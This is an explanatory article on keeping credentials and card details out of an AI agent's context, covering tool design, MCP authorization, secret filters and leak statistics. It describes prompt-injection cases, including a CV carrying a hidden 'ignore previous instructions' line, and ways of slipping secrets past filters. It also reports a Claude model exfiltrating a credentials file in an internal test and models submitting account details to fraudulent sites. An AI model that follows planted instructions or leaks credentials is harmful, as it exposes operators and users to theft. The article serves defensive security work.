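# Keeping credentials and card details out of a language model's context

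## Why a model can use a secret without seeing it

A large language model takes in text, and often images, and writes text in reply. Its context is everything it can draw on as input when it writes, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results that other software has added. Many companies now connect these models to tools that can look up a record, send a message or pay a bill. The term "agent" usually means a model that works through a task by choosing one tool after another.

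Most of the services behind these tools act only on a request that carries a secret. A secret is any value whose disclosure lets someone else act or pay, such as an API key, a password or a card number. Developers sometimes write a key straight into a model's instructions, but the model can usually do its work without it, because other software can attach the real value once the model has chosen what to do. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model picks the identifier of a connection to a service, and a trusted component outside the model supplies the authentication.

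### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant built on a language model. The assistant looks up orders, sends invoices, books couriers, issues refunds and buys replacement parts. A customer writes that order 4417 has not arrived.

1. The harness, which is the ordinary program that calls the model, runs its tool calls and stores the conversation, sends the model its context. Along with the shop's instructions and the customer's message, the context holds a definition of each tool: its name, what it is for, and the arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, these definitions go into the system message, so the model reads them as it reads everything else.
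2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request with the name of the order-lookup tool and the argument 4417. At this point nothing has happened except that some text exists. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."
3. The harness passes the request to the tool's code, which logs in to the shop's database with a password and fetches the record.
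4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the model the whole thing again: the earlier messages, the tool call and the result. The model then writes either another tool call or an answer to the customer.

The harness resends the conversation every time it calls the model, so a secret that enters the context normally stays there for the rest of the session.

| Component | What it can read |
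|---|---|
| Model | Instructions, conversation, tool definitions and tool results |
| Harness | All of the above, and its own settings |
| Tool code | The arguments the model wrote, and any secret the operator has given the tool |
| Outside service | The finished request, secret included |
| Code the model writes, running in a sandbox | Whatever files and settings the sandbox contains |

In the order lookup, the password reaches the tool's code and the database, and the model gets only the order record. The model cannot read the tool's code either. Anthropic states that all its models see of a tool is its definition and the result it returns. This is also true of tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search.

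A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code that the model writes or chooses, keeps secrets from the model less reliably. The model does not read the sandbox's files directly, but it can write code that prints them, and the output generally comes back as a tool result. A short program can therefore bring a secret from the sandbox into the model's context.

### What the shop has to protect

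Each of the assistant's jobs depends on a different secret.

| Task | Secret behind it | What a holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | Database password | Read, and perhaps change, every record open to that login |
| Send invoices | Signed URL for the invoice file | Download the invoice until the link expires |
| Book couriers | The courier company's API key | Book collections on the shop's account |
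| Issue refunds | OAuth access token from the payment company | Send refunds, within the limits of the access token |
| Buy replacement parts | The shop's card number, expiry date and security code | Pay online sellers with the shop's money |

An API key is a string that a company issues to its customers' programs so that its servers can tell whose account a request belongs to. An OAuth access token does a similar job with more restrictions. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) explains that a server issues the token to a program with the owner's approval, and the program presents it in place of the owner's username and password. The token carries a scope (the set of actions and resources it permits) and usually a time limit, which is an hour in the paper's sample response.

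A signed URL is a web address with permission built in, so the person who opens it needs no account. The example in Google Cloud's *Signed URLs* gives access to one picture for 15 minutes, and Google allows a maximum of seven days. On Amazon's storage service, anyone with the link can use it any number of times before it expires, but only for actions its creator has permission to take, according to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*.

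The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the card industry's security rules, sets the official terms for card details. Its *Glossary* calls the full card number the primary account number, or PAN, and defines the security code as the three- or four-digit value printed on the card.

Most of these secrets are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them, without further proof of identity. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that every party possessing it can use in the same ways. AWS also calls its signed URLs bearer tokens. Ordinary API keys work like this too, as do card details typed into a web page, unless the bank asks for an extra check. A copy works as well as the original, and the service cannot distinguish a thief from a legitimate user.

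*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends access tokens tied to one sender, who must also show knowledge of a second secret before the server will accept them. A stolen token is useless by itself, but the second secret must still be stored safely.

"Token" has three meanings in this field. An access token is a credential. To people who build language models, a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and OpenAI counts and bills tool definitions in these units. Kenney and colleagues use this sense in their title. In payments, a token is a substitute value. For example, the PCI SSC uses "index token" for a random value that a table matches to one card number. An access token is itself a secret, while a substitute value is meant to reduce the number of systems that have to handle one.

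### Why it matters who can write to the context

If a copy of a credential works as well as the original, it is dangerous to let a model read one when strangers can influence what the model writes. Strangers can often do this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that a model reads to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks a person into giving something away.

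*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One CV contains a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate, who never had access to the recruiter's system. David C writes that this problem may never go away entirely. A programmer can pass a user's text to a database in a form that the database will never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from other text.

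The shop's assistant reads emails from customers and replies from couriers, and any of them could contain such a line. Andrea Chiarelli describes the resulting leak in *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, from Auth0, which sells login software. He had reviewed an agent with an API key in its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. He argues that a message asking which values the system prompt contained would be enough to extract a key placed there, and adding "never reveal this" does not reliably prevent it.

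Training a model to resist the attack and adding automated monitoring, as OpenAI does, probably makes the attack harder than "trivial", Chiarelli's word for it. But a busy assistant reads many messages, and a bearer credential only has to leak once to be compromised. A defence that works nearly every time is therefore much less adequate for protecting a long-lived API key than for preventing rude replies.

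### The argument

The case for keeping the secret away from the model is short enough to set out premise by premise.

1. A service accepts a request only if the request carries the right secret, or a proof made from it.
2. The service checks the finished request, and it makes no difference to the check which program added the secret.
3. The model's part is to choose the request: which tool, and with which arguments.
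4. That choice does not depend on the characters of the secret.
5. A program other than the model sends the request.
6. Therefore the program that sends the request can hold the secret and add it on the way out, and the model can do its part without reading it.

The premises about the service describe how web requests ordinarily work. In a three-line sample request from Jones and Hardt, the first line gives the resource the program wants, the second gives the server's name, and the third contains the access token. A model can decide what goes in the first line while another program fills in the third. A signed URL is harder to divide because the address and the permission are a single string. Because of how the tool-call loop works, a program other than the model sends the request.

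The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which a refund can illustrate. To issue one, the model has to judge whether the customer is owed money, for which order, and how much. If the payment company replaces the shop's access token overnight, the correct refund stays the same, even if every character of the token changes. Seeing those characters therefore wouldn't help the model decide.

A model can use a tool without seeing its key because the model only writes a request, and the tool's code contacts the service. Auth0's Chiarelli describes how developers mistakenly reason that the tool needs the key and the model calls the tool, so the model needs the key. In Chiarelli's example, a developer builds an assistant that sends notifications to phones and makes the server key a required argument of the tool. The developer then has to put the key in the system prompt so that the model can fill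 in the argument. Chiarelli fixes this by deleting the argument and having the tool's code fetch the key from its own settings when it runs. The model still supplies the device and the message. OpenAI gives similar advice for reasons unrelated to secrecy, saying that a refund tool should not require the model to supply an order number the application already has.

Kenney and colleagues tested the arrangement in September 2026 on a working product, Corvic Security Vault. Code in a sandbox sent a request without a credential to GitHub, a site where programmers store software. GitHub answered as it would to a logged-in user, so something outside the sandbox had supplied the credential. The credential did not appear in replies from services that repeat back whatever they receive, and OpenAI's servers rejected a similar request because it lacked authentication. The testers work for the company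 that makes the product and ran only 16 checks, but one working case is enough to support the argument above, which concludes that the arrangement is possible.

Their other test connection failed because Corvic's software was set up to put the key in a header, one of the labelled lines sent with a web request, while the provider expected it in the web address. The provider refused the request and nothing leaked. Whoever handles the secret instead of the model has to know how each service accepts it.

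Keeping the access token out of a model's context only prevents the model from reading it. The model can still send a request for a refund that nobody is owed, and the tool will attach the token to that request too.

Kenney and colleagues trace this principle to least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Least privilege means that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires. Reading a secret is a privilege, and if premise 4 holds, the model's job does not require it.

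### What does the model need to do with the value?

Premise 4 holds for the refund but could fail for another task, so each value needs its own check. A model might need to use a value, name it, compare it, show part of it, or compute on its characters.

To book a courier, the model only needs to use the API key. The key has to accompany the request, but nothing about it needs to be in the context. When there is more than one credential to choose from, the model also has to name the right one. If the shop has one card for parts and another for postage, the model can indicate which to charge with a label such as "parts card". The connection identifier serves this purpose in the design that Kenney and colleagues describe.

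A model can tell a customer whether two card numbers match without having either number in its context. For example, she might ask whether the card that paid for an order is the one now saved on her account. Ordinary code can compare the two stored numbers and return yes or no, which the model passes on. If she asks which card it was, the model has to show part of the number, and the last four digits are normally enough. The card industry already limits what people see in the same way. PCI SSC defines masking as concealing a segment of the card number on screens and receipts when there is no business need to view all of it.

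A model seems to need the full value only when it has to work on the characters themselves. For example, a supplier's website might reject the shop's card, and a member of staff might ask the assistant whether two digits are swapped. Or the courier's key might stop working, probably because of a stray space at the end. Even in these cases, a few lines of code could often run the check and report only the result.

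## How secrets enter a model's context, and what filters catch

A model can end up reading a secret it doesn't need, even without an attacker. In the simplest case, someone includes the secret in a message. A member of the shop's staff might paste the courier company's API key into the chat and ask why it has stopped working, or a customer might email her full card number because she thinks it will speed up her refund. The harness adds the whole message to the conversation, so the model reads the secret.

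Developers also put secrets into the context, through both system prompts and skills. Skills, which many agents can load, are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular job. When an agent uses a skill, its harness copies the instructions into the context. Auth0 gives the example of a skill for posting to Slack whose author has written the access token into the instructions and told the model to attach it to every call.

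Coding agents come across secrets during ordinary work. Programmers often keep keys in a file named .env, from which a program loads them into its environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to a running program. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, warns that if Claude reads this file, its contents enter the tool output. A command that prints an environment variable likewise puts its value in the plaintext transcript. An agent trying to find out why a program will not start has good reason to print these variables, and may well print all of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) points out that environment variables hold many services' secrets in one place, and that reading them does not appear in the record of opened files.

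GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting secrets, analyzed data from the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, in which malicious code packages collected secrets from thousands of computers. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), lists 33,185 different secrets found on 6,943 machines. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. According to GitGuardian, 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets. Over half of all the machines were servers that build and test software, so the figures do not describe the typical laptop.

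Tool results can also contain secrets that nobody meant the model to see. If the shop's database refuses a login and the error message includes the whole connection string, with the password, the harness passes that message to the model as a tool result. A successful lookup can also expose a secret. If someone typed the password for the courier's website into the notes on order 4417, the assistant gets it along with the delivery address. People do write secrets in such places. Of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside organisations in 2025, 28% arose entirely outside code, in tools like Slack and the task tracker Jira.

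### The copies, and the five-stage chain

The harness resends the conversation with every call, so a key pasted once is sent many times. If another company runs the model, each call sends the key to that company's servers, which may keep a copy for as long as the contract allows. *Credential leak via error messages*, an account by the vendor PolicyLayer, traces a secret from a single error into the conversation history, the transcript logs, the caches providers use to avoid processing the same text twice, and the monitoring tools that record the model's inputs and outputs. The model may also repeat the secret in its reply.

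Kenney and colleagues add the agent's memory (the notes it keeps between conversations) and the code it writes. If the shop asks for a script that books couriers, a model with the key in its context may write the key into the script, and the key is then stored wherever the shop keeps its code. Kenney and colleagues describe the whole process as a chain of five stages.

| Stage | What happens | If the secret never enters |
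|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A message, prompt, source file, tool definition or settings file brings in a reusable secret | Disappears |
| Propagation | History, logs, memory, generated code and error reports copy it | Disappears |
| Trigger | Prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary mistake leads the model to disclose or misuse it | No secret to disclose, but misuse of the tool is still possible |
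| Execution | A credential with broad permissions authorises reading, deleting, publishing or spending | Remains |
| Persistence | A long-lived bearer credential goes on working outside the session it came from | Remains for any copy that gets out another way |

Introduction and propagation disappear only if the secret stays out of both the context and the environment where the agent's code runs. Execution remains because the tool will attach the credential to harmful requests as well as proper ones. Persistence also remains, because moving a key into a vault (a store that releases secrets only to authorised software) does not make the key expire sooner.

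Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding their company's vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are their own judgements of their employer's product, and they warn against reading them as probabilities. Still, the difference between the two reductions is what one would expect from the chain.

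An agent with access to a secret can be induced to leak it almost every time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a Claude model sent a file of credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of an internal test in February 2026.

### How common are leaks?

The largest count concerns public code. GitGuardian detected 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to a program's code) made during 2025, 34% more than its revised total of about 21 million for 2024. The previous edition of its report had counted 23,770,171 for 2024, but GitGuardian has since improved the software that discards false positives and reprocessed its data back to 2021. This removed roughly a tenth of the earlier count, which gives some idea of how much any such count depends on the detector.

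This kind of count shows that credentials are abundant in material that coding agents routinely read. Even a perfect count would not show how many of the secrets worked, whether anyone had used them, or whether a language model had ever read them. The problem may be worse in private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones.

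GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. I would not rely on the exact 3.2% figure, because it is higher than the worst monthly rate in the same report, which was 31 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits.

By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working alone. For much of the year the commits made with Claude Code were also about twice as long, so each had more room for a leak.

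Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied something closer to what a model reads. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace and found 3,156 with signs of credential handling. They ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, each with its own marker. Each skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the content it processed. Three reviewers then judged the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

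Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed leaks; 83 of these were malicious and 437 were careless. The careless skills had 1,371 separate faults, of which 1,007 (73.5%) exposed information through printed output and similar channels. For example, a programmer might print an access token while testing and forget to delete the line. In an ordinary program on her own computer, this would be a minor flaw because the token would appear only on her screen, but an agent's harness captures printed output and adds it to the context. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and its refresh token, a second credential that a program uses to obtain new access tokens.

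The 3.1% is probably too low for that marketplace, since the initial keyword search set aside 8,343 skills that nobody ran. On the other hand, most of the 1,427 verdicts depended on whether a skill had declared that it would send a credential somewhere and whether it needed to. That is partly a matter of opinion, although the reviewers usually agreed.

Other researchers have examined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools.

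- GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked when the company checked them. It puts part of the blame on official setup guides that show keys written straight into the file. The model does not necessarily read that file, so this is a count of secrets open to the public.
- *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) reports an automated analysis of the code of 10,655 MCP servers, which turned up bearer tokens, API keys and plaintext login details among the leaked data.
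- *Exposed by Design* (2026) covers live tests of 414 servers on the open internet in July 2026. The testers found exposed tokens on 18 of them, about 4%.
- In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), 29% of 7,973 live servers relied on fixed tokens or API keys, the kind of credential that makes the persistence stage worse.

In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the account details of invented users and sent the models to simulations of genuine and fraudulent websites. The fraudulent ones had flaws such as a misspelled address or a certificate warning. They counted a leak only if the model submitted the details. All seven models leaked details, both when the user had told them to log in and when their only instruction was to sort an inbox.

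The models leaked less often while sorting the inbox, but they also left more genuine tasks undone. When Ahmed and colleagues gave them the list of trusted addresses and told them to check it, most leaked less and completed more of those tasks. That is encouraging, but ordinary code can also compare an address with a list, and a persuasive email won't change the result.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a secret enters a model's context during a normal working day. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, notes that no benchmark measures leakage under realistic development conditions, and that scanning repositories misses output that an agent produces but never saves.

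### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for programmers, maintains a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The current edition, published in August, draws on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection still ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The 2025 entry on system prompt leakage is now "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool definitions. Operators should assume that outsiders can discover all of this material, and should keep credentials out of it.

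OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. If a leaked prompt reveals a password, the mistake was storing the password there. OWASP recommends moving credentials to systems that the model does not access directly and leaving permission checks to ordinary code that behaves the same way every time.

OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, which covers sensitive information more generally, recommends masking or removing such information before training a model on it, and giving the model access only to the data its task requires. It too warns against relying on an instruction that tells the model not to reveal data.

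A separate OWASP list for MCP, still in beta, opens with token mismanagement and secret exposure. OWASP names hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets that remain in a model's memory or in protocol logs, and warns that attackers can recover them through prompt injection or debugging records. Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to handling this risk on its Azure cloud, gives a hypothetical example in which a developer writes a database password into the code of his MCP server and puts the code on GitHub, where automated bots find the password within hours.

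### How a filter recognises a secret

A filter searches text for secrets and, when it finds one, blocks the text, masks the secret or raises an alarm. An operator can run one on users' messages, on tool results before the model reads them, and on logs before storing them. In two of its products, Anthropic routes tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results before they enter the context. A small, fast model can do this inspection. For logs, Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorisation headers, cookies and signed URLs but keeping the name of the connection, so that investigators can still see what happened.

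The simplest filters look for known prefixes. Some AWS access keys start with "AKIA", and a private key file has a standard opening line, as *Argus* (2025), a paper on detecting leaked secrets, explains. A match of this kind is rarely an accident. But many passwords and home-made tokens have no prefix, so filters also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

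Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of the i-th distinct character. The word "password" has 2.75 bits per character, and a string of 20 characters with no repeats has 4.32. A filter that flags everything above 4 would miss every hexadecimal key, because 16 possible characters allow at most 4 bits per character. It would also miss most passwords that people make up and flag harmless random identifiers.

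A filter can check card numbers with the Luhn formula, which doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a test number used by payment companies, the total is 30. One in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so a shop that uses 16-digit parcel numbers would get many false alarms if it relied on the Luhn formula alone.

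Trained detectors learn from examples to judge a string by its surroundings. The same 32 characters are more suspicious after "password =" than in a list of file names. GitGuardian combines prefixes, entropy and trained models, then uses another model to discard false positives. It accepts that this model will sometimes discard a borderline case. In its internal tests, about 99% of detections were real.

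That figure would not carry over to an agent's tool results, where secrets are probably much rarer. Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. One tool result in 10,000 holds a secret, the filter catches 95% of the secrets (its recall), and it wrongly flags 0.5% of the clean results. Over a million results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No secret | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

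Of roughly 5,095 alarms, 95 are real, or about 2%. On public commits, about 74% of the same filter's alarms would be real, because secrets are more common there. By GitGuardian's count, 1.5% of public commits contain one.

Staff who had to read about 50 false alarms for every real one would soon stop reading them carefully. The harness could mask every match automatically, but then one clean result in 200 would lose a string that the model might need, such as a parcel number. If the false-alarm rate were a hundred times lower, about two in three alarms would be real, but the filter would still miss five in every hundred secrets.

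### What gets past, and what filters are still good for

The 95% in the example is also optimistic, because secrets don't always arrive in forms the filter is built to detect. Chen and colleagues show a skill whose developer had stored a client secret in Base64, a common way of rewriting data as plain letters and digits. Base64 turns an opening "AKIA" into "QUtJQ", so a filter that looks only for the original prefix misses it. A filter can decode Base64 before it searches, but there are endless ways to rewrite a string, and someone trying to get a secret out can choose one the filter doesn't check.

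Splitting a key can get it past a filter for a similar reason. If half the key arrives in one tool result and half in the next, the filter may match neither half, but the model has both in its context and can join them. A key in a screenshot escapes any filter that reads only text. Filters can also miss keys for new services, even when nobody is trying to hide them. GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025, and says that protection always lags behind new providers.

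Developers sometimes expect too much of ignore files. A .gitignore file lists the files that Git, the version-control program, should leave out of a commit. A .env file listed there stays on the disk, and any program running with the developer's permissions can open it. An instruction such as "do not read secrets" does not prevent access either, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes it as a preference rather than enforcement.

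Claude Code's rules for denying access to a file cover its built-in file tools and the common commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the file directly. To block the script too, the sandbox or operating system has to refuse access, or the developer has to keep the file somewhere else. The handbook suggests asking Claude to try to read the file to confirm that the rule works.

Filters are still useful, because most of the leaks described so far were accidents, and accidents tend to involve common keys in their usual format. A filter on the chat box can catch the courier's key before the harness sends it anywhere, and Kenney and colleagues suggest offering the user a proper way to connect the service at that moment. GitHub's filter, which blocks many common credentials before they become public, is probably one reason the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable, according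 to GitGuardian. A filter on logs can also detect a secret that has already leaked, so that somebody can replace it.

### After a leak

Replacing a secret means issuing a new one (rotation) and revoking the old one so that the service no longer accepts it. Deleting the message is not enough, because copies remain in the logs, the caches, the monitoring tools and the model provider's systems, along with any that a thief has made. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed hard-coded credentials from 107 repositories, but the same credentials survived in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

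Many owners never revoke their exposed secrets. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had found to be valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. The company says teams leave keys alone for fear of breaking something, because a key often sits in several repositories, build systems and software images at once. So it is worth recording where each key is used before anything goes wrong.

If the courier's key appears in a conversation, the shop can issue a new key, put it in the tool's settings, check that a booking goes through, and then revoke the old one. If somebody is already misusing the old key, the shop should revoke it first, even though bookings will stop for a while. The shop doesn't need to wait for proof of theft. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected unauthorised access to its users' stored secrets in 2024, it advised affected users to replace them,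 although its announcement did not establish that all of them had been stolen.

The shop should then check the courier's records for bookings it did not make, starting from the day the key first entered the context. Next, it should clean up the copies, which matters most for secrets it cannot revoke. If a customer has sent her card number, only her bank can replace the card, so the shop should tell her and delete the number wherever it finds it. The shop also needs to close the route through which the old key leaked, because a new key in the same system prompt will leak the same way.

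## Tools that log in on the server

The most direct way to keep a credential out of a model's context is to give it to the tool instead, as the shop does with the database password for order lookups. But even if the password stays secret, the tool can still return far too much information, depending on what its definition allows the model to request.

### A bad tool definition and a better one

A developer in a hurry might give the assistant a single tool for the whole database. In simplified form, its definition could look like this:

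```json
{
  "name": "query_database",
  "description": "Run any SQL command on the shop's database.",
  "arguments": {
    "connection_string": "text",
    "sql": "text"
  }
}
```

Most databases accept commands written in a language called SQL. The connection string contains the database's address, login name and password, so making the string a tool argument repeats the mistake with the notification key in Auth0's example.

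With the `connection_string` argument deleted, the tool's code can supply the database password and keep it out of the model's context. But the model still writes the SQL, so an instruction planted in an email could lead it to request every customer's address, or a settings table where somebody has saved the courier company's API key. The tool result would then bring that key into the context.

A better definition leaves the model with one choice:

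```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up one of the signed-in customer's orders.",
  "arguments": {
    "order_number": "text, 4 to 8 digits"
  }
}
```

Here the developer writes the SQL in advance. The model cannot name another table, because no argument accepts one.

Narrow tools make the assistant less flexible. If a manager wants to know how many parcels went out last week, the shop needs a tool other than `get_order`. For a support desk with a dozen routine jobs, writing the extra tools takes a modest amount of programming. An assistant for the shop's accountant, whose questions nobody can list in advance, may need to run arbitrary SQL queries. The shop could then connect the tool to a copy of the data without names, addresses or keys, so that the worst query would expose little more than sales figures.

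### Following order 4417 through the better tool

Suppose the customer, whose account number is 208, has signed in to the shop's website and asks in the chat window what happened to order 4417.

1. The model writes a call to `get_order` with the argument 4417.
2. The harness validates the argument before it runs anything. "4417" passes, while "4417 or any other order" fails because it isn't a string of digits.
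3. The tool's code reads the account number, 208, from the customer's signed-in session.
4. The code fetches the password for a database login called `order_reader` from the vault.
5. The code sends the database a parameterised query, which is fixed SQL with gaps for the order number and the account number.
6. The database checks what `order_reader` has permission to read, and returns at most one row.
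7. The tool passes four fields from that row to the harness, which adds them to the context.

The query itself is short:

```sql
SELECT status, courier, sent_on, due_on
FROM orders
WHERE order_number = $1 AND customer_id = $2
```

The tool sends the values for `$1` and `$2` separately from the SQL, and the database never runs them as commands. If order 4417 belongs to another customer, the query finds nothing and the tool returns "no such order". It should return the same message for a number that doesn't exist, so nobody can use the assistant to find out which order numbers are real.

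The query also leaves out the column for staff notes, where somebody typed the password for the courier's website.

| Value | Where it comes from | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | The model, from the customer's message | Yes |
| Customer's account number | The signed-in session | No |
| Database password | The vault | No |
| SQL | The developer | No |
| Status, courier and dates | The database | Yes |

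The account number has to come from the session, even though it isn't secret like the password. If it were an argument, someone could write "I'm customer 311, where are my orders?" and the model might well fill in 311. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes nearly the same mistake, in which a server accepts the email address a user gives as proof of who she is. A session is better evidence because the website created it after checking her password, and nothing in the conversation can change it.

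Customers who write by email have no session, and a sender's address is easy to forge. The assistant can send them a sign-in link and look up the order only after they have signed in.

The same rule applies to identifiers that the tools issue. If one tool creates a shopping cart and returns its ID, the model supplies that ID in later calls, and an attacker could supply the ID of someone else's cart. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends storing each of these identifiers with the user's ID, taken from a verified token, and rejecting the identifier if anyone else presents it.

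The database can enforce its own limits. `order_reader` should be a read-only role, so that a mistake in the tool's code cannot delete an order. PostgreSQL and some other databases also support row-level limits. An administrator writes a rule that compares the customer number on each row with a number the tool sets at the start of the request, and the database hides every row that doesn't match. If a programmer omits `AND customer_id = $2` from a query, the customer still gets only her own orders.

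These row-level limits depend on the tool setting the right number every time. Most servers reuse database connections, so unless the code clears the number between requests, one customer's request could run with another customer's number. The limits would also do little for the tool that accepts free-form SQL, because the model could write the command that changes the number.

### How agent frameworks hide values from the model

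Programmers usually write an ordinary function, and an agent framework (a library for building agents) generates the tool definition from the function's parameters. But `get_order` needs the customer's account number and a database connection as well as the order number. A definition generated from all of its parameters would list all three as values for the model to fill in.

Frameworks get round this with a special parameter that they leave out of the definition. OpenAI's *Context management*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK, describes an object, confusingly called "local context", that the programmer creates and passes in when starting the agent. The framework gives this object to every tool but never sends it to the model. In OpenAI's example, the object holds a user's name and ID, and a tool for looking up the user's age takes no other input. The model therefore calls the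 tool with no arguments, and the tool's code uses the object to work out whose age to fetch.

LangChain, another widely used framework, has a parameter called `runtime` for the same purpose. In one example from LangChain's *Tools*, the code can read the whole conversation state, but the model sees only an argument for the name of a user preference. LangChain suggests using the hidden parameter for user IDs and session details. LangChain's *InjectedToolArg* describes a label that programmers can use to hide a single argument.

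The example in Pydantic's *Dependencies* is closest to the shop's situation because it includes a key. Pydantic AI passes tools an object of "dependencies", which in this case contains an API key and a program for making web requests. A tool that fetches material for jokes takes this object and a subject. The model chooses the subject, and the code puts the key in the request's header. The rest of the function's parameters become the definition that the model reads, according to Pydantic, and the framework validates the arguments before the function runs. Written this way, the first lines of the shop's tool would be:

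```python
@agent.tool
async def get_order(ctx: RunContext[ShopSession], order_number: str):
```

The model would see `order_number` and nothing of `ctx`.

Leaving a value out of the definition doesn't stop it from reaching the context another way. Pydantic AI lets programmers write instructions with gaps, such as "Hello {{name}}", and fills the gaps from the dependencies. If the same object holds a name and an API key, a mistake in the template could put the key in the system prompt. A tool can also return the hidden object, or print it during debugging.

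Some frameworks save an agent's progress in checkpoints so that it can resume after an interruption. An answer in *How to send sensitive data like auth tokens across nodes*, a thread on LangChain's forum, warns that these checkpoints include the agent's state and configuration, and any secrets in them. Even if the model never read the checkpoint, the secret would be stored in one more database. The answer recommends passing an access token in the separate runtime context instead.

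Keeping the secret out of the hidden object is safer still. The object can hold the customer's account number and a function that connects to the database, and the function can fetch the password from the vault when the tool needs it. Anyone who accidentally prints the object then sees the function's name instead of the password.

### Local and remote MCP servers

The hidden parameter works when the shop writes its own tools. When somebody else supplies the tools, the harness and the tools are separate programs, often from different companies, and they need an agreed way to handle credentials. MCP sets rules for this, which depend on where the server runs. The MCP client is the part of the harness that connects to a server.

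A local server runs on the same computer as the client, which starts it and communicates with it through the server's standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that such a server read its credentials from its environment. The user or an installer typically writes the courier's API key into a settings file, and the client passes the key to the server as an environment variable.

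A remote server runs elsewhere and communicates over the web. Authorisation is optional in MCP, but servers that have it should use OAuth, which works like this:

1. The client sends a request without an access token, and the server refuses it. The refusal includes the address of a short description of the server and may list the scopes that the client needs.
2. The client reads the description to find the authorisation server, the program that signs users in and issues access tokens.
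3. The client opens a browser, where the user signs in and approves the connection.
4. The authorisation server sends the client a code through the browser. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and proves in the process that it is the program that started the login.
5. The client puts the access token in a header of every later request.

An ordinary program carries out all five steps, so the access token does not need to enter the model's context. MCP forbids putting the token in the web address, which servers often record in their logs.

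The client also has to name the server the access token is for, in a field called `resource`. The server must check that the token was meant for it and reject any other. Without that check, someone who stole a token for one service could try it on others.

### Why an MCP server may not pass the client's access token on

Suppose the shop connects its assistant to an MCP server run by a bookkeeping company, and this server has to look up refunds at the payment company. The server would be easiest to build if it forwarded whatever access token the client sends. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this practice, which MCP calls token passthrough, and requires the server to obtain a separate access token from the payment company.

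The model wouldn't see the token even if passthrough were allowed. The ban protects the shop from the other programs in the chain. With passthrough, the shop would have to give the bookkeeping company an access token for the payment company, and anyone who broke into the bookkeeper's server could use it. With separate tokens, the shop's client sends one that works only on the bookkeeper's server.

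The Model Context Protocol guidance adds that token passthrough can make incidents harder to investigate. A server that forwards tokens it cannot read may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the payment company's logs may show requests as coming from the wrong program. A thief with a stolen token could also use the server as a relay for taking data. Passthrough can also lead to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it.

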